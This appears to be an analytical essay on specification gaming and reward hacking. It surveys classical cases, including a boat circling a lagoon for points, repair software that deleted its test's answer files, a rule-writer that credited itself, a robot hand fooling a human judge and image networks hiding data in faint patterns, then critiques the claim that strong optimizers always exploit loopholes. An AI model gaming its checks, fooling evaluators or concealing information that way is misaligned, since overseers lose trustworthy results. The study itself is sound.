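# Do strong optimizers always find loopholes? The argument from classical cases of specification gaming

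## What does it mean for an optimizer to find a loophole?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an objective as written without achieving what its designer wanted. The term is used mostly in artificial intelligence and simulated evolution, where people give a computer program a numerical measure of success and let it search for whatever scores well. The search occasionally produces something that scores very well but is useless. From the 1980s to about 2020, researchers recorded dozens of such results, including simulated creatures that toppled over instead of walking and repair software that deleted the files holding the correct answers. When the measure is a reward, researchers usually call the behaviour reward hacking. In *Specification gaming*, an essay from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) compare it to a student getting the right answers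 by copying another's homework, without learning the material.

Many authors take these cases as evidence of something general about search itself. Judging that inference takes a few exact terms.

### Optimizers and what they see

An optimizer is any procedure that searches for candidates scoring high on an objective. The candidates may be robot bodies, lines of code or ways of steering a boat. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016), a paper on the theory of search, defines an optimizer as a rule that takes a description of the search space and a list of the candidates tried so far with their scores, $(x_1, y_1), \ldots, (x_n, y_n)$, and returns the next untried candidate. The function that assigns the scores is called the objective function, and *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) lists "fitness function" and "cost function" as other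 names for it.

Most of the classical cases come from two families of optimizer. The first is the evolutionary algorithm, which works like animal breeding. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of first-hand stories from researchers in the field, uses the example of a legged robot that has to learn a stable gait. The researcher starts with a population of control programs, most of which work badly. A simulator runs each program and records how far the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm copies the programs that went farthest, makes small random changes to the copies, and runs the new generation in the simulator. After enough rounds the robots walk much farther, although the researcher gave the algorithm no information about legs.

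In the second family, reinforcement learning, a single learner (the "agent") improves by trial and error. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes this as a repeating cycle. At step $t$ the agent is in some internal state $z_t$, and its policy $\pi$, the rule that turns states into actions, picks an action $a_t = \pi(z_t)$. The environment then returns an observation, and the agent updates its state. The agent also receives numerical rewards, and training adjusts the policy to increase their total. In "deep" reinforcement learning the policy is a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a sequel to the collection by Lehman and colleagues, gives the example of a cleaning robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

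A reinforcement learner may observe more than its reward, including every pixel on the screen, but only the reward ranks one behaviour above another. In the evolutionary case, the ranking comes only from the distance walked. If a researcher sees a robot shuffling along on its back and disapproves, the disapproval has no effect on the search unless it changes the robot's score.

### Three things that can come apart

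Suppose the designer of the cleaning robot intends to get a clean house with everything where it belongs. That intent is hard to write down, so the designer uses a scoring rule that rewards the robot as visible clutter goes down. The rule is applied in a particular environment, here a set of rooms with cupboards and a camera that covers only some places. Dharna and colleagues point out that such a robot might push things under tables or into the wrong cabinets, since a hidden sock earns the same reward as a sock in its drawer.

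Visible clutter is a proxy here, an objective that stands in for what the designer wants but can differ from it. Designers sometimes use proxies out of carelessness, but Dharna and colleagues give two reasons why proxies are often unavoidable. The real goal may be achieved so rarely that rewarding it alone teaches the learner nothing, or it may be hard to state precisely, as with a suitably polite tone of conversation.

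A little notation keeps the three apart. Let $x$ be a behaviour, $E(x)$ what happens when the environment runs it, and $R$ the scoring rule. The optimizer works on

$$f(x) = R(E(x)).$$

Let $U(x)$ be how good the designer would judge the result to be. $U$ does not appear in $f$. The objective (the scoring rule together with the environment that computes it) is imperfect if it ranks at least two behaviours the wrong way round, so that $f(x) > f(y)$ while $U(x) < U(y)$. This definition is easy to meet, since the optimizer need not be able to reach $x$, and few objectives outside board games would count as perfect. A high-scoring behaviour is an intended solution if it does what the designer wanted, and an exploit, or loophole, if it does not.

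In this notation, an exploit can also be traced to either the scoring rule or the environment. The rule may reward the wrong thing even though the environment behaves as the designer expected, as with the hidden socks. Or the rule may be reasonable, but the environment may contain something the designer did not know about, such as a bug in the simulated physics that lets a robot slide where it should have to walk. Lehman and colleagues sort their cases this way, into "misspecified fitness functions" and "unintended debugging", and Dharna and colleagues draw much the same distinction. It matters in practice because the designer has to change the rule in the first case and fix the bug in the second.

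The line between exploiting the environment and exploiting the reward is blurry, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. They discuss game-playing agents that won battles by wandering out of bounds, where the game's own program took over their units. They class this as an exploit of the environment because the researchers fixed it by repairing the boundary. If the researchers had added a penalty to the reward instead, the same behaviour would have counted as an exploit of the reward. Krakovna and colleagues treat the environment as part of the task specification. On their view, the trouble with a simulator bug is a false assumption about the world, probably one that never occurred to the designer, and a real traffic system with an unnoticed security hole would have the same trouble. The distinction makes no difference to the optimizer, because it optimizes only $f$.

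### The boat race

In the best-known case, from December 2016, OpenAI was training reinforcement learners on CoastRunners, a motorboat racing video game. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), an OpenAI blog post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes what happened. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. The researchers used the score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing, and included the game in an internal benchmark for learning systems on racing games.

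The trained agent steered into an isolated lagoon and never finished the race. It turned in a wide circle, knocking over the same three targets again and again, timing its movement to hit them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track. According to OpenAI, it scored more points than anyone could by completing the course in the normal way, and on average 20 percent more than human players. The human players were presumably racing, so we can't infer from this gap how a person told only to collect points would have scored.

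Why did circling pay? Say that a normal run of the course yields at most $S$ points, that each target in the lagoon is worth $v$, that one circle takes time $c$, and that the agent has time $T$ in total. Circling then earns about $3vT/c$, and it beats racing whenever

$$\frac{3vT}{c} > S.$$

Every quantity here depends on the game's design. If the targets took twice as long to reappear, $c$ would roughly double and circling would earn half as many points. If they stood too far apart for one tight circle, or if the race ended after a couple of minutes, the inequality might fail, and racing might well score highest. Dharna and colleagues ask whether the agent would still have learned to circle with the targets in slightly different places or with no lagoon, and they answer "Likely not." This is a judgement, not an experimental result, but the arithmetic supports it. The rule "points for targets"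 would have been the same on the altered track, and it would still have left out finishing. So the exploit depended on the lagoon as well as the flaw in the rule.

Some retellings of the case differ slightly from OpenAI's account. Krakovna and colleagues describe the points as a shaping reward, an extra reward that designers add for intermediate steps to make a task easier to learn. In OpenAI's account, the points were the game's own score, which the researchers used unchanged. Dharna and colleagues call CoastRunners an Atari game, but OpenAI ran it through Universe, its own software for training agents. Clark himself, in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (2025), recalls a boat that set itself on fire so it could run over the target again, whereas in the original post the boat scores well *despite* the fires. None of these changes affects the main result, though the last makes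 the boat sound more purposeful than a policy that had merely learned which movements score points.

### Failures, exploits and welcome surprises

An exploit is behavior that earns a high score without producing the intended result. If the score is also low, as when a boat runs into the first wall and stays there, the behavior is only a poor solution. A boat that finishes the race but misses most of the targets does what the designers wanted and scores badly, so training would steer the agent away from that behavior.

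A case bears directly on what strong optimizers do only if the learner found an exploit rather than a poor solution. If a learner gets stuck in a silly routine when the intended behaviour would have scored higher, its search was weak, and a better search might fix the problem. But the boat scored higher by circling than it could have by completing the course normally, so a better search would not have stopped it.

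Exploits are also easy to confuse with good solutions that nobody expected. The standard example comes from the Go match between AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, held in Seoul in March 2016. AlphaGo, a DeepMind program, had learned first from human games and then from playing against itself. Its move 37 in the second game was a "shoulder hit", a stone placed diagonally against an opposing one, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn to make that move only on the third or fourth line. David Silver of DeepMind, in an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, recalls that shocked onlookers wondered whether the operator had put the stone in the wrong place. Marc Lanctot recounts in the same collection that staff in DeepMind's London office who had helped to build the program spent the next hour or two trying to work out what the move was for. According to Hassabis (2026), in *From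 games to biology and beyond*, the stone turned out about a hundred moves later to be exactly where AlphaGo needed it to win.

Move 37 and the circling boat both came out of a search for a high score, and both looked like mistakes to people who knew the game. They differ in how the objective relates to the designers' intent. AlphaGo's objective was to win at Go under the rules of Go, which is also what its designers wanted, so there was no gap to exploit. Strangeness therefore doesn't show that an optimizer has found a loophole. Google put the chance of a human playing Move 37 at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's own move 78 in the fourth game, which helped him to his only win of the match.

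The intended goal is less clear in most tasks than in Go. Krakovna and colleagues describe a spectrum with Move 37 at one end and, at the other, a robot arm that flipped a toy block over when it should have stacked it. They write of the solutions along this spectrum that "we don't have an objective way to distinguish between them." They probably couldn't have one, because if $U$ existed in a form that a machine could check, the designers would have used it as the objective. Someone has to judge whether the behaviour was wanted, and the answer can depend on the purpose. Krakovna and colleagues say that gaming is a good sign for a researcher who only wants to know whether an algorithm can maximise a given score. CoastRunners was part of a benchmark for learning algorithms, and the boat's run was a success as a test of scoring points. It counts as an exploit because the researchers wanted to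 know about racing.

### The general claim

Optimization strength here means how thoroughly a search covers the possible behaviours and how high a score it can reach, whether or not it games the specification. This definition leaves out loopholes so that experiments can test whether strong optimizers find them. If strength meant being good at finding what the designer overlooked, strong optimizers would find loopholes by definition. Krakovna and colleagues expect that even when a specification is only slightly wrong, a very good algorithm might find an intricate solution far from the intended one, while a poorer algorithm would miss it and end up closer to what the designer wanted.

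The general claim is that any strong optimizer given an imperfect objective will find and use exploits. Sources differ in how close they come to this claim. OpenAI's post says only that proxies often work well and sometimes lead to undesired or dangerous actions. Lehman and colleagues suggest that surprise may be "a universal property of all complex evolving systems", but surprise includes welcome discoveries as well as loopholes. Dharna and colleagues come closest. They conclude that creativity "and even mischief" are the rule for AI agents, after comparing a simulated humanoid, trained with a method that draws on reinforcement learning, with a six-legged robot whose gaits came from an evolutionary algorithm. Both ended up travelling with their feet off the ground. Clark reports that when Amodei first saw the boat, he said, "It explains the safety problem". Nine years later, Clark sees no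 difference between the boat and a language model being trained to be helpful.

People cite the classical cases in support of the general claim because their optimizers have so little in common. Evolving robot bodies and training a neural network on a boat race are quite different procedures, and the people who ran them mostly had goals other than finding loopholes. If loopholes appear in both, it is natural to suspect the one thing the procedures share, the search for a high score.

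## What do the classical cases show?

The twelve cases below cover a wide range of optimizers, tasks and designers. The earliest involves a rule-writing program that its author described in 1983, and the latest date from 2017. Victoria Krakovna keeps a public list of such cases, which she announced in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018).

### Falling over for distance

In 1994 Karl Sims, at the computer maker Thinking Machines, evolved virtual creatures made of connected blocks. The evolutionary algorithm changed both the creatures' bodies and the networks that drove their joints. Sims scored each land creature by its average ground speed over ten simulated seconds. He hoped for clever limbs or snake-like crawling, but according to Lehman and colleagues, he got tall, rigid creatures that fell over, and some that somersaulted to travel further.

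A rough calculation suggests why height paid. A thin column of height $h$ that topples on the spot ends with its centre about $h/2$ to one side of where it started. Over a run of length $T$, that gives an average speed of

$$\frac{h}{2T},$$

and the column needs no muscles to achieve it. Doubling the height doubles the score.

Sims inspected the most successful creatures from each run and fixed the test by making every creature collapse before he measured its speed. The simulator first ran without friction or muscle forces until the creature's centre of mass had sunk as low as it would go. Under the new test, the algorithm produced creatures that shuffled, crawled and hopped.

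Peter Krcah, who built on Sims's work with a different simulator in the 2000s, wanted creatures that jumped. He first scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Most of the results were creatures about 15 cm tall that jumped about 7 cm off the ground, as he wanted. But occasionally a run produced a tall tower that stood still and scored well because its centre of gravity was already high.

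Krcah then changed the measure. Let $h_i(t)$ be the height of block $i$ at time $t$, and let $k$ be the block nearest the ground at the start. The new score was

$$\max_t h_k(t),$$

the greatest height that this particular block reached. A motionless tower now earned nothing, since its bottom block stayed on the floor. The figures from the next experiments looked excellent, with some very tall creatures improving on the earlier jumps almost tenfold. When Krcah watched them move, he saw a few large blocks, rather like a head, on top of a long thin pole. The creature kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, and the foot swung high into the air. It had not jumped at all.

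Lehman and colleagues do not describe a second repair, but the measure Sims had used for his own jumpers would probably have worked. It was the greatest height reached by whichever part was lowest at the time, $\max_t \min_i h_i(t)$. An upside-down pole scores close to zero on it because its head is on the ground.

### Passing the tests without fixing the program

The same thing happened in software repair as with virtual animals. GenProg is an evolutionary algorithm that makes small changes to a faulty program and keeps the versions that pass more tests. It often worked as intended. In their retrospective, *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* (Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), its developers value it mainly as proof that a machine could generate useful patches for non-trivial bugs.

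When MIT Lincoln Labs evaluated GenProg, one of the faulty programs was supposed to sort numbers and sometimes failed. The researchers' tests checked that the output was in order, that is, that

$$a_1 \le a_2 \le \cdots \le a_n.$$

GenProg produced a version of the sorting program that always returned an empty list. An empty list contains no pair of numbers in the wrong order, so it passed the tests. The tests did not check that the output contained the same numbers as the input, which sorting also requires. Lehman and colleagues take this case from a keynote address by one of GenProg's developers, Weimer (2013), *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms*.

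In another case, programs scored higher the closer their output came to an ideal output stored in text files. After several generations, many candidates with perfect scores appeared all at once. The researchers examined them by hand and found them still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran, and the test function awarded full marks when the files were missing, so the other candidates received full marks too. Lehman and colleagues cite Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, for this incident.

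In a third project, the researchers capped each program's processor time to stop runaway computations. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever, which used no processor time. In all these cases, the researchers changed the fitness function or banned the behaviour and eventually got properly repaired programs.

### Errors in the simulated world

Sims scored his swimming creatures on how fast they moved through simulated water, which was a reasonable rule. The flaw was in the simulator, which at first used the Euler method to calculate motion. This method calculates the forces at one instant and treats them as constant until the next, which is accurate enough for slow movement but lets errors build up when movement is fast.

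A weight on a spring shows how. Suppose it swings back and forth at angular frequency $\omega$, and the simulator advances time in steps of length $\Delta$. The weight's energy should stay the same, but the simplest form of the Euler method multiplies it at every step by

$$1 + \omega^2\Delta^2.$$

Doubling the frequency of the swing quadruples the energy that the simulation wrongly adds at each step. Some of Sims's swimmers twitched small body parts very quickly and moved through the water at unrealistic speeds.

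Sims had similar trouble with jumping. Some creatures knocked the corners of two of their own body parts together, which triggered an error in the collision code that threw them into the air. After he patched the simulator, the creatures evolved many other ways of moving that obeyed the laws of physics.

Robert Feldt ran into a different numerical error in 1997. He was evolving control software for the equipment that stops aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software adjusts the pressure on the drums to stop the aircraft quickly but smoothly. A good score required low mechanical stress on the aircraft, hook, cable and pilot. Feldt thought the problem was hard and expected evolution to need many generations. Almost at once it produced controllers with nearly perfect scores, even for heavy bombers.

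The speed of this success made Feldt suspicious. He found no bug in the evolutionary algorithm, so he checked the physics simulator and found that some controllers created forces too large for the computer to store. A number that outgrows its storage space can roll over to zero, like a car's mileage counter after its last nine. The simulator therefore sometimes recorded an enormous force as zero and calculated no stress. On a real carrier, those controllers would have been disastrous. Lehman and colleagues say the episode led Feldt to propose using evolution to find bugs in software.

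Two further cases rest on recollection, since Lehman and colleagues cite no earlier publication for either. In one, William Punch worked with physicists to look for new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, perhaps something like a buckyball, a hollow cage of carbon. The physicists supplied a well-tested model of the forces between carbon atoms, and an evolutionary algorithm searched for arrangements with low energy under that model. It found very low energies by putting all the atoms at the same point in space.

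Real atoms repel one another strongly at very short distances, but the model evidently did not penalise a distance of zero. The physicists asked why the algorithm had violated the laws of physics, and Punch's team asked why the model had allowed this. The physicists patched the model to rule out overlapping atoms. The next run again produced excellent energies, this time by violating another physical law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

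The other recollected case took place in 1997, in a graduate course that Risto Miikkulainen taught at the University of Texas at Austin. The students wrote programs to compete at five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an infinite board. Most submitted conventional search programs, but one entry was a neural network trained by evolution. It took the board as input and output the coordinates of its next move. Its output units used an exponential function to cover a wide range of coordinates, so modest internal values could produce huge outputs. For example, an internal value of 20 gives $e^{20}$, or about 485 million.

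The evolved player won many of its games by opening with a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored copy of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, and the contest rules counted the forfeit as a win for the evolved player. The flaw was in the other students' programs, which were part of the player's environment, rather than in a physics model.

### An oscillator that picked up the radio

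Exploits can occur in physical hardware as well as in simulators, which always contain errors of some kind. *The Evolved Radio and its Implications* (Bird and Layzell, 2002) describes one such case. Layzell was trying to evolve an oscillator, a circuit whose output voltage rises and falls at a steady rate, here 25,000 times a second. The algorithm could connect ten transistors in different ways through a board of electronic switches. For each design, a computer set the switches, and instruments measured what the real circuit did.

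Oscillation is very unlikely to arise by chance in a network of transistors. When Layzell rewarded only oscillation, the search could not get started. He therefore also rewarded the strength of the output, even if the output was only noise. For a frequency above 60 hertz, the score was

$$a + k\,\frac{f_{\min}}{f_{\max}}\left(f_{\text{target}} - \left|f_{\text{target}} - f\right|\right),$$

where $a$ is the average strength of the output, $f$ its average frequency, $f_{\min}$ and $f_{\max}$ the lowest and highest frequencies in twenty samples, and $k$ a constant. The second part is largest for a steady signal at the target frequency. The first part rewards any strong signal, whatever its source.

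Ten of the twenty runs ended in a true oscillator within one percent of the target. But an oscilloscope showed that some other high-scoring circuits had a weak output whose frequency fluctuated rapidly. These circuits were amplifying radio waves from nearby computers. The waves were steady enough over the two-millisecond sampling period to earn a good score.

A radio needs an aerial, and the printed metal tracks on the circuit board served as one, connected to an open switch with extremely high electrical resistance. In many of the circuits that did not oscillate, the output voltage rose when a person's hand came near. Bird and Layzell report no repair, because they were more interested in the radio as a new kind of sensor that no designer had specified. They also mention oscillators that stopped working when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

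### Taking credit and fooling the judge

The remaining cases come from optimizers other than evolutionary algorithms. Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat built at Stanford, searched for useful heuristics, rules of thumb of the form "if this holds, try that". It wrote new heuristics by modifying old ones. For each one, it recorded whoever or whatever had created it and a number called Worth, with a maximum of 1000. *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, an article from the Alicia Patterson Foundation, gives the example of an energy gun in a fleet design game, whose Worth started at 500 and eventually fell to 100 while the Worth of better weapons rose.

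One of the first heuristics that Eurisko wrote, H59, quickly reached a Worth of 999. Lenat recalls in *EURISKO* (1983) that this caused excitement, and that he could not at first see what the rule was doing so well. Close monitoring showed that whenever Eurisko made a new conjecture of high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

This was hard to prevent because Eurisko's rules had full access to its code, including any safeguard that Lenat added. He eventually set apart a small layer of code that the rest of the system could not modify.

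In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind reported an exploit that arose while they were training reinforcement learners from human judgments, without a written reward function. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one, a separate program learned to predict these choices, and the learner received the predictions as its reward. One task was to grasp an object with a simulated robot hand. The learner moved the hand between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping the object. The clips looked successful because a flat image gives little information about depth. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make distances easier to see.

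CycleGAN is an image translator, and its training involves neither evolution nor reinforcement. It adjusts neural networks by gradient descent, a long series of small changes that each reduce a measured error. In the case in question, one network $F$ turned aerial photographs into street maps, and another network $G$ turned maps back into photographs. The maps had to look like real ones. In addition, for each photograph $x$, training reduced the difference

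$$\left\lVert G(F(x)) - x \right\rVert$$

between the original and the version rebuilt from the map. This second requirement should make the map a faithful translation, because $G$ has nothing else to work from.

In 2017, Casey Chu, Andrey Zhmoginov and Mark Sandler noticed that the rebuilt photographs contained details, such as skylights on a roof, that were not visible on the map. The first network had encoded these details in the map as a pattern too faint for people to see, and the second network had learned to read it. The networks met both requirements, although the map's visible content was not enough to reproduce the photograph. In 2019, Dina Bashkirova, Ben Usman and Kate Saenko tried adding noise to the translated image during training, which makes a faint pattern harder to use.

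The table lists the cases in roughly chronological order. It shows the decade in which each case was first published, except for the tic-tac-toe contest, for which it shows the decade of the contest itself.

| Case | Optimizer | Domain | Decade | Type of flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-crediting heuristic | Rule-writing program | Discovery of heuristics | 1980s | Credit records open to editing |
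| Falling creatures | Evolution | Virtual animals | 1990s | Falling counted as travel |
| Twitching swimmers | Evolution | Virtual animals | 1990s | Error in simulated physics |
| Aircraft brake | Evolution | Control engineering | 1990s | Number overflow |
| Tic-tac-toe player (recollection) | Evolution of neural networks | Board game | 1990s | Opponents' programs could crash |
| Somersaulting poles | Evolution | Virtual animals | 2000s | Height of the wrong block |
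| Accidental radio | Evolution | Electronic hardware | 2000s | Any strong signal rewarded |
| Empty list | Evolution of programs | Software repair | 2010s | Incomplete test |
| Deleted target files | Evolution of programs | Software repair | 2010s | Answer files open to deletion |
| Hand in front of the camera | Reinforcement learning | Simulated robotics | 2010s | Judge could not see depth |
| Hidden image data | Gradient descent | Image translation | 2010s | Invisible signals allowed |
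| Carbon atoms at one point (recollection) | Evolution | Physics of materials | Undated | Gap in the energy model |

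## How does the argument get from the cases to a general property?

Authors who draw a general lesson from these cases rarely set out the steps in their reasoning. They state the lesson in a sentence or two, often hedged with "may" or "suggests", and their conclusions vary widely in strength even though they use much the same evidence.

### What the proponents wrote

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), is an influential early statement of the argument. They write that the "proliferation" of reward hacking across so many domains suggests that it "may be a deep and general problem", and they expect it to become more common as agents and environments grow more complex. The paper came out that June, six months before OpenAI's post about the boat race, and mentions few real cases. These include the evolved radio, advertising systems with runaway feedback, and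 glitches that let learning programs win video games. Many of the other examples concern an imaginary office-cleaning robot that might close its eyes to avoid seeing a mess. They also concede that simple systems may not have the problem, or that developers can correct it there without much harm.

In 2018 Lehman and colleagues argued from 32 stories. They offer "no formal proof" and rely on the diversity and abundance of the stories to conclude that surprise in digital evolution is "common, rather than a rare exception". They also suggest that surprise may be universal, based partly on cases without any loophole, such as Thomas Ray's self-copying programs, which gave rise to parasites that ran their neighbours' copying code. Their claim about loopholes is narrower. They think a mismatch between what researchers meant to select and what they did select is probably the most common way digital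 evolution surprises people.

Krakovna and colleagues call specification gaming "common" based on about 60 examples. Their point about very good algorithms and slight misspecifications leads them to infer that correct specification can matter more as algorithms improve.

Dharna and colleagues make the boldest claims, in August 2026. They point out that a 2019 reinforcement learning experiment by David Ha, run in a two-dimensional simulator, produced exploits of body shape closely related to those of Sims's toppling creatures. From such pairs they conclude that reward hacking is not specific to any one algorithm and "can occur in any objective-maximizing system". They also predict that a system able to achieve its goal by reaching outside the intended sandbox "will do so", and they say that constraints become less reliable as optimizers become more capable.

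Two versions of the argument from 2014 start with a reason why search should go wrong. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) considers a system that optimizes a function of $n$ variables when the objective depends on only $k < n$ of them. He writes that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", which is bad if people care about one of those variables. A case in the collection by Lehman and colleagues fits this well. Christian Gagné's group evolved a lens system that performed twice as well as two families of designs that earlier work had identified as probably optimal. It met the formal specification, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick.

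Extreme values arise only if there is some link between the variables in the objective and those outside it. Suppose a robot divides a budget $B$ of effort between $x$, which counts towards its score, and $y$, which does not:

$$f = x, \qquad x + y = B, \qquad x, y \ge 0.$$

The best score comes at $x = B$ and $y = 0$. If $x$ and $y$ had separate budgets, optimizing the score would not push $y$ in either direction. Russell's "often" allows for such cases.

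The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its most alarming form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he called it "perverse instantiation". The machine does what you ask, but the request turns out to be "most satisfiable in unforeseen and destructive ways", as the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 12* puts it. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), Bostrom argues that even a minor error in its goals could make a superintelligence with a decisive advantage over everyone else fail catastrophically. This is a claim about what could happen, and Bostrom thinks there could be many harmless failures too. He makes little use of the classical cases, although he briefly alludes to the evolved radio, as How We Get To Next's *Animals vs Robots* notes.

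### The argument in steps

Taken together, these statements suggest an argument with four premises:

1. Optimizers of many kinds have found exploits, in many domains and under many designers.
2. The best explanation of this spread is something common to all optimization, namely that the search ranks candidates by score alone.
3. Stronger optimizers have more of whatever produces exploits.
4. Real objectives are almost always imperfect.
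5. Therefore, strong optimizers given real objectives will game them.

The cases described above establish premise 1, provided "many" means only a modest number. Premise 4 is also plausible. In the block-stacking task, the designers rewarded the robot arm for the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller specification would also require the top face to be above the bottom one, and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block. A designer can easily leave out one of these conditions.

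Sometimes designers know that their measure is imperfect but have to use it anyway. In the dungeon game NetHack, the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom and return to the surface, but learning programs succeed so rarely that researchers commonly train them on the game's score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters repeatedly.

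Premise 2 is stronger than the comparison between algorithms can support. If evolution and reinforcement learning both produce a certain kind of exploit, the cause cannot be peculiar to either of them. But the cause might still be something else the experiments shared, such as crude physics simulators or rushed designers.

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. The weakest random search ranks behaviours by score alone, just as the best reinforcement learner does, so stronger optimizers don't do this to a greater degree. A stronger search covers more behaviours, so it finds more intended solutions as well as more exploits, and it settles on whichever kind scores higher.

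Dharna and colleagues describe a later experiment with the building game Minecraft that illustrates the difficulty. Researchers at OpenAI trained networks to imitate human players, then improved them by reinforcement learning, with rewards for obtaining items. A glitch could put an item in the player's inventory that the player had not made. The item was useless, but the reward function counted it. An agent that started from a broad model of human play learned to use the glitch and did not learn even the preliminary steps to making a pickaxe, whereas an agent that started from a model of the opening minutes of human games did not use the glitch. The researchers hypothesize that the second agent was already better at gathering materials and making simple tools. If so, its greater skill at the task kept it from using the glitch.

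The argument also needs a premise missing from the list, which is that the flaw in the objective affects the best scores. An objective can be flawed only in how it ranks mediocre outcomes. If an intended solution still has the highest score, a perfect optimizer will find it and the flaw won't affect the result. This might have happened in the boat race if the targets had reappeared more slowly. The definition of perverse instantiation assumes the missing premise, since it covers only requests that are *most* satisfiable in an unforeseen way.

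### Four conclusions of rising strength

People who cite the classical cases may have any of four conclusions in mind:

- Some optimizers game some objectives.
- Gaming is common among optimizers with imperfect objectives.
- Gaming becomes more likely as optimization strength increases.
- Every strong optimizer games every imperfect objective.

The last of these is the literal reading of the general claim. Everyone quoted above accepts that some optimizers game some objectives, or at least that they can. The table shows how much more each of them claims.

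| Source | Gaming is common | More likely with strength | Every strong optimizer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues | Suggested ("may be") | Expected, for more complex agents and environments | Not asserted |
| Lehman and colleagues | Asserted, mainly of surprise in evolution | Not asserted | Suggested for surprise, not for gaming |
| Krakovna and colleagues | Asserted | Possible now, likely to get harder to manage | Not asserted |
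| Dharna and colleagues | Asserted | Asserted | Asserted where the system can succeed by leaving the sandbox |
| Russell | "Often", when the objective omits variables | Not asserted | Not asserted |
| Bostrom | Not asserted | Errors become more dangerous with great power | Not asserted |

So the general claim is stronger than what most of its supposed proponents wrote. Even the prediction by Dharna and colleagues applies only if the system can reach its goal by the forbidden route. The prediction is still bold, because a system that can cheat might score higher by doing the task properly.

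The four conclusions also need different evidence. The boat is enough to show that some optimizers exploit loopholes. Showing that this is common requires knowing how often it happens. To show that it increases with an optimizer's strength, we would have to compare weak and strong searches on the same objective. One clear counterexample would refute the claim that strong optimizers always find loopholes.

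Krcah's first experiment with jumping creatures looks like a counterexample to the claim that strong optimizers always find loopholes, because it produced motionless towers only occasionally. A defender of the claim could reply that the search was too weak to find the tower every time. That may be true, but the defender would need to measure the search's strength by something other than how often it found the tower.

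### Counting, agreement and mechanism

The sentence from Amodei and colleagues about "proliferation" contains three kinds of inference. "Proliferation" is an argument from the number of cases, the phrase about many different domains is an argument from agreement among varied sources, and "deep" suggests an underlying mechanism.

The number of known cases can't show how common gaming is unless we also know how many searches did not game their objectives. Sixty examples would be stronger evidence that gaming is common if researchers had run a hundred experiments with imperfect objectives than if they had run a hundred thousand. The catalogues don't give the total number of experiments. Lehman and colleagues recognise the gap and suggest surveying how often researchers in the field are surprised, though this would still count surprises rather than exploits. The number of cases also matters less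 if the conclusion is about strong optimizers and most of the searches were weak.

For agreement among varied sources, the total matters less than independence. Suppose that each of ten reports is twice as likely under one hypothesis as under another. If the reports are independent, together they favour the first hypothesis by

$$2^{10} = 1{,}024$$

to one. If all ten trace back to a single cause, such as a shared simulator, they favour it by only two to one.

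The humanoid and the six-legged robot, which Dharna and colleagues compare as products of reinforcement learning and evolution, show how hard it is to judge whether cases are independent. Sumeet Batra and colleagues trained the humanoid with a method that rewards new behaviours, and asked it to explore every possible amount of foot contact, including none. They also removed the rule that ended a trial when the robot's torso dropped too low, to see what would happen. The six-legged robot's gaits came from MAP-Elites, which also collects varied behaviours. Both algorithms searched for unusual ways to move, so they have more in common than the labels "reinforcement learning" and "evolution" suggest.

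An argument from mechanism doesn't need many cases. Someone who knows why ice floats doesn't need to test many pieces to conclude that ice floats in general. But anyone making such an argument does need to show that the mechanism operated in the recorded cases and also operates in the new cases the conclusion covers.

Amodei and colleagues give six causes of reward hacking, while Russell gives one. A robot may see only part of the office it has to clean. A complicated agent has more strategies available, so it is more likely that one of them can exploit a bug. A reward for something abstract may depend on a learned judge, which unusual inputs can fool. A measure that normally goes along with success may stop doing so when an agent optimizes for it, which is known as Goodhart's law. For example, a robot rewarded for using cleaning supplies might pour bleach down the drain. Feedback can also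 distort a measure, as when an advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular still. Finally, some physical device has to compute the reward, and an agent with enough freedom might tamper with it.

These causes are general in that they can affect many tasks, which is a good reason to doubt that every case is a separate blunder. They fit less well with premise 2, which attributes the cases to a single cause in the search itself, because several of them are reasons why objectives are hard to write. Only some get worse as the optimizer gets stronger, chiefly the number of available strategies, the pressure on a measure and the ability to tamper. Whether any mechanism must operate in every optimizer is a question for theory.

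Proponents tend to use each of the three inferences to defend the others. They can cite the mechanism when someone objects that the catalogues list cases without a total to compare them with, and they can cite the variety of cases when someone doubts the mechanism. This is legitimate when each inference has some support of its own, but sixty anecdotes and an untested mechanism do not amount to a measured trend.

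### Rival explanations

Probability theory gives a way to ask how much weight the cases carry. Let $G$ be the general claim, $R$ a rival explanation and $E$ the classical record. Bayes' rule says that

$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(R \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid R)} \times \frac{P(G)}{P(R)}.$$

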